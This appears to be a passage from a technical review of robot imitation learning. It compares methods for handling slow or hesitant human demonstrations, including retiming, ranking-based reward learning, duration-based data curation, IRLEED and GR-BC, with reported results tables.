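| Folding a towel, speed prior | 29 of 30, 5.52 s | 30 of 30, 3.85 s |
| Stacking cups, RePace | 23 of 32, 41.6 s | 22 of 32, 21.4 s |
| Putting a cup in a basket, RePace | 26 of 32, 26.8 s | 24 of 32, 14.3 s |
| Moving chicken to a plate, RePace | 20 of 32, 23.8 s | 19 of 32, 14.8 s |

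The times cover successful trials only, and the two sets of experiments used different policies and recordings, so the results don't show which method is better. RePace lowers success only slightly here, but the drop is clearer in simulation. On one set of 40 tasks, RePace lowered success from 97.5% to 92.5% and made successful trials 36% shorter, while doubling the speed everywhere lowered success to 84.6%. On eight pick-and-place tasks in a simulated kitchen, RePace lowered success from 48.0% to 41.2%, and once Lee and colleagues counted the time spent on failures, each success took longer than before.

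Time-to-goal labels computed from retimed recordings would also include less of a pause, or none of it. Both teams trained only policies, so they did not test whether retiming improves a value function.

### Learning from an order

Retiming can make a robot faster than its demonstrators, but it can't improve their route. Ranking the recordings can lead to a better route, because the learner can infer what makes one recording better than another. In T-REX (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), someone ranks the recordings, and the learner uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward function that gives the better recording in each pair a higher total. A robot then practices with that reward.

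Suppose three recordings show people taking 5, 7 and 10 ticks to reach the door four paces away, and the faster ones are ranked higher. A reward that subtracts one point per tick explains this ranking. The best plan under that reward takes four ticks, which is faster than any of the recordings.

D-REX (2019) creates the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs that policy with increasing amounts of random action. It ranks the attempts from least to most noisy, assuming that more noise means worse behavior, and learns a reward from the ranking. If the reward captures what gets lost as noise increases, a robot trained to maximize it can do better than the original copy.

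A pause can break this assumption. A faithful copy of the corridor demonstrator takes seven ticks on average, four of them at the pause spot. Replacing 20% of its actions with a random choice between stepping forward and standing still lowers the average to 6.7 ticks, because the copy leaves the pause spot sooner and loses only a little time elsewhere. D-REX would rank these noisier but faster walks below the slower ones and could learn that hesitation is good.

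Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) refined the idea by fitting a curve to how performance falls as noise increases. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, object that both this method and D-REX require explicit knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Newer reward models such as Robometer are again trained by comparing recordings, but on many robots and tasks at once.

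### Duration as a measure of quality

Recordings can be ranked by duration without extra labeling. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent project, WARP-RM, sorts recordings of T-shirt folding into quality tiers this way. But ranking by duration lets pauses affect the reward again. Suppose two recordings are identical except that one includes a 50-step phone call. To rank that recording lower, the learner has to give a negative reward to the place where the person took the call, just as it penalized the waiting spot when raters disliked a delay.

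Duration can also enter a ranking unnoticed. Some methods score recordings by the frequencies in the robot's motion, because jerky or hesitant control should look different from smooth control. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), for example, ranks recordings by spectral power and reports consistent improvements. Xu and colleagues analyzed a score that adds up the power of the gripper's position at every frequency. By a standard identity, this sum equals

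T² × (average squared distance of the gripper from the origin),

where T is the number of frames. The order of the frames doesn't affect the result, so the score can't distinguish smooth motion from jerky motion. In a task that involves placing a nut, the average squared distance varied little, and the score ranked the recordings almost exactly by length, with a correlation of 0.999. A 50-step pause in a 100-step task would more than double the score, since 1.5² is 2.25.

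A recording's length often does reflect the operator's skill. When Xu and colleagues kept the shortest quarter of 300 recordings of the nut task, 60 of the 75 came from the more skilled operators and three from the least skilled. But a policy may learn the task just as well from a slow recording as from a fast one. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* measured this with two simulated tasks and two groups of operators. On the nut task, the less experienced group took 1.93 times as long as the other group, and policies that copied them were slow too.

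Engineers needed 1.55 times as many recordings from the less experienced group to get the same success rate with a 25-second limit, but only 1.11 times as many with a 100-second limit, so most of the apparent difference in quality came from finishing late. On a task of moving a can, though, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the difference remained.

The value of a recording also depends on the others in the dataset. Training programs usually draw short clips at random from all the frames, so the slower group, whose recordings were longer, supplied 66% of the clips in a half-and-half mixture. The mixture needed 13% more recordings than expected from the values of the two groups. Drawing equally from each recording did not solve this, so the extra clips from slow operators were not the main cause.

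*TUCO* (2026) divides methods for choosing robot data into those that measure the quality of each recording, those that estimate its influence on the trained policy, and those that look for diversity. Xu and colleagues tested all three kinds on the nut task.

| Recordings kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 300 | 79.7% |
| Shortest half | 76.5% |
| Half with the least jerky motion | 77.6% |
| Half chosen by estimated influence | 77.2% |
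| Random half | 70.7% |
| Shortest quarter | 63.0% |
| Quarter chosen by one measure of diversity | 41.7% |
| Random quarter | 62.5% |

Choosing the shortest half of the recordings worked better than choosing at random but no better than keeping them all. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues found no selection that clearly beat the full dataset, although the results don't rule out a useful gain. The diversity measure did badly. It favors unusual paths, which are often clumsy, and 51 of the 75 recordings it selected came from the least skilled operators.

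Small changes in testing can also make a selection method look good. In three training runs, keeping the shortest three-quarters of the recordings appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the same runs differently, success was 80.5% with the full dataset and 79.5% with the selection.

Influence methods don't require a definition of a good recording. *CUPID* (2025) runs a trained policy, records which attempts succeed, and estimates how each demonstration affected the results. A long recording can therefore rank highly if it helps the policy succeed. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the influence ranking was almost unrelated to length, but the rankings from three separately trained policies agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.31.

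*Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates the influence of each recorded action, so it could keep the useful parts of an interrupted recording. It compares each action with the most relevant example in a validation set, because averaging over all examples gives noisy results. Finer selection does not always help. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) chose a separate quality measure for each phase of a task. This was never the best of the three strategies compared on three tasks, and it was the worst on two of them.

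### Estimating each person's bias and precision

A learner that knows who made each recording can compare the demonstrators. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, assumes that everyone pursues the same true reward r but misjudges it in their own way. Person i follows the noisy-rational model as if the reward were r + εᵢ, where εᵢ is that person's bias. Each person also has a rationality parameter, βᵢ, which measures their precision.

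The method estimates the shared reward r together with each person's bias εᵢ and precision βᵢ. Like maximum-entropy IRL, it compares recorded feature counts with predicted ones, but it does this separately for each person. It uses each person's differences to adjust that person's bias, and the sum of everyone's differences, weighted by βᵢ, to adjust r. People who seem to choose more precisely therefore have more influence on r. With no biases and every βᵢ set to 1, the method becomes ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which Beliaev and Pedarsani prove does only as well as the average demonstrator.

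The recordings alone can't separate the shared reward from the biases. Adding 2 points for a painting to the shared reward and subtracting 2 from everyone's bias leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalize large biases in the version that uses neural networks.

Suppose all five demonstrators are equally precise, but one lingers by the painting as if it were worth 2 points. Choosing the biases with the smallest sum of squares assigns 0.4 points to the shared reward and the other 1.6 to that person's bias. If a slow gripper makes all five linger this way, the biases are all zero and the shared reward gets the full 2 points.

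The tests on simulated demonstrators favored IRLEED, because most of the demonstrators behaved much as it assumes. In a grid, its policies earned on average 30.3% more reward than those from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In Lunar Lander, learning only from recordings of biased and imprecise demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator. IQ, the IRL method it builds on, scored 0.81 times as much as the best demonstrator.

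For the test with human data, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled Atari players with recordings of a simulated expert.

| Training data and method | Space Invaders | Qbert |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert only, IRLEED | 768 | 8,049 |
| Human players only, IRLEED | 123 | 1,087 |
| Both, IQ | 755 | 8,182 |
| Both, IRLEED | 910 | 9,336 |

IRLEED made better use of the mixture than IQ did. But the human recordings worked badly alone because they came from screenshots of a web browser, with different colors and timing from the simulated game. The result therefore shows that IRLEED can use data from a mismatched source, but it is little evidence of how the method handles hesitation. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward only in the grid, and they offer no guarantee that it is closer to the true reward than an ordinary estimate is. Also, because IRLEED gives each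 person a single precision, one phone call can reduce the influence of all that person's recordings.

### Weighting each action

In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each short chunk of actions its own weight. Their method, GR-BC, links frames from different recordings if all three camera views match and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. It then searches backward from successful endings to find the fewest steps left from each frame. SARM also weights chunks by progress, but people have to mark the task's stages.

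GR-BC gives a chunk of 30 frames, or one second, no weight unless it brings the robot closer to success by more than a small margin. A chunk also gets no weight if progress falls by much partway through. Standing still in an unchanging scene therefore gets no weight, while a good recovery from a failed attempt can still be useful. Li and colleagues marked 100 stretches in successful recordings where the robot or operator had made things worse. GR-BC's progress estimate fell in 92% of them, compared with 69% for Robometer and 48% for SARM.

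On four precise tasks, such as inserting a memory stick, GR-BC reached 91% success after several rounds of practice and human correction, finishing ahead of three other training methods on every task. But a mistaken match between frames can create a false shortcut, and Li and colleagues warn that the shortest path may not be the safest, because the search ignores force and the risk of collision.

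### Habits that everyone shares

A filter can delete a pause that every demonstrator makes by detecting that the robot isn't moving, but a detour that everyone takes is much harder to detect. If every ranked recording contains the same detour, it adds the same amount to each recording's total reward, so its value can't be inferred from the ranking. D-REX may learn to favor the detour, because an accurate copy of the demonstrator follows it more reliably than a noisy copy does. The other methods also need either a demonstrator who did better or outside knowledge of what the task requires.

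| Method | Main assumption | Labels or extra data needed | What it cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle filter | Stillness has no purpose | None | Slow movements and detours |
| SCIZOR | Normal progress keeps pace with time | None | A detour that everyone takes |
| Speed prior | The faster group's pace suits the task | A faster group, labeled as such | Slowness shared by both groups, and all detours |
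| RePace | The scene shows where care is needed | A task instruction | At least half of any pause, and all detours |
| T-REX | The ranking reflects quality | A ranking of the recordings | A habit found equally in all the recordings |
| D-REX | Noise makes behavior worse | No ranking, but trials of the copied policy | A shared habit that noise disrupts |
| Ranking by duration | Shorter is better | None | Faults that take no extra time, and delays common to all |
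| Influence estimates | Past trials show which data helps | Success or failure of the policy's trials | A fault present in every recording |
| IRLEED | People share a reward but have different biases | Who made each recording | A bias that everyone shares |
| GR-BC | Frames that look alike are interchangeable | Success or failure of each recording | A detour with no recorded shortcut |
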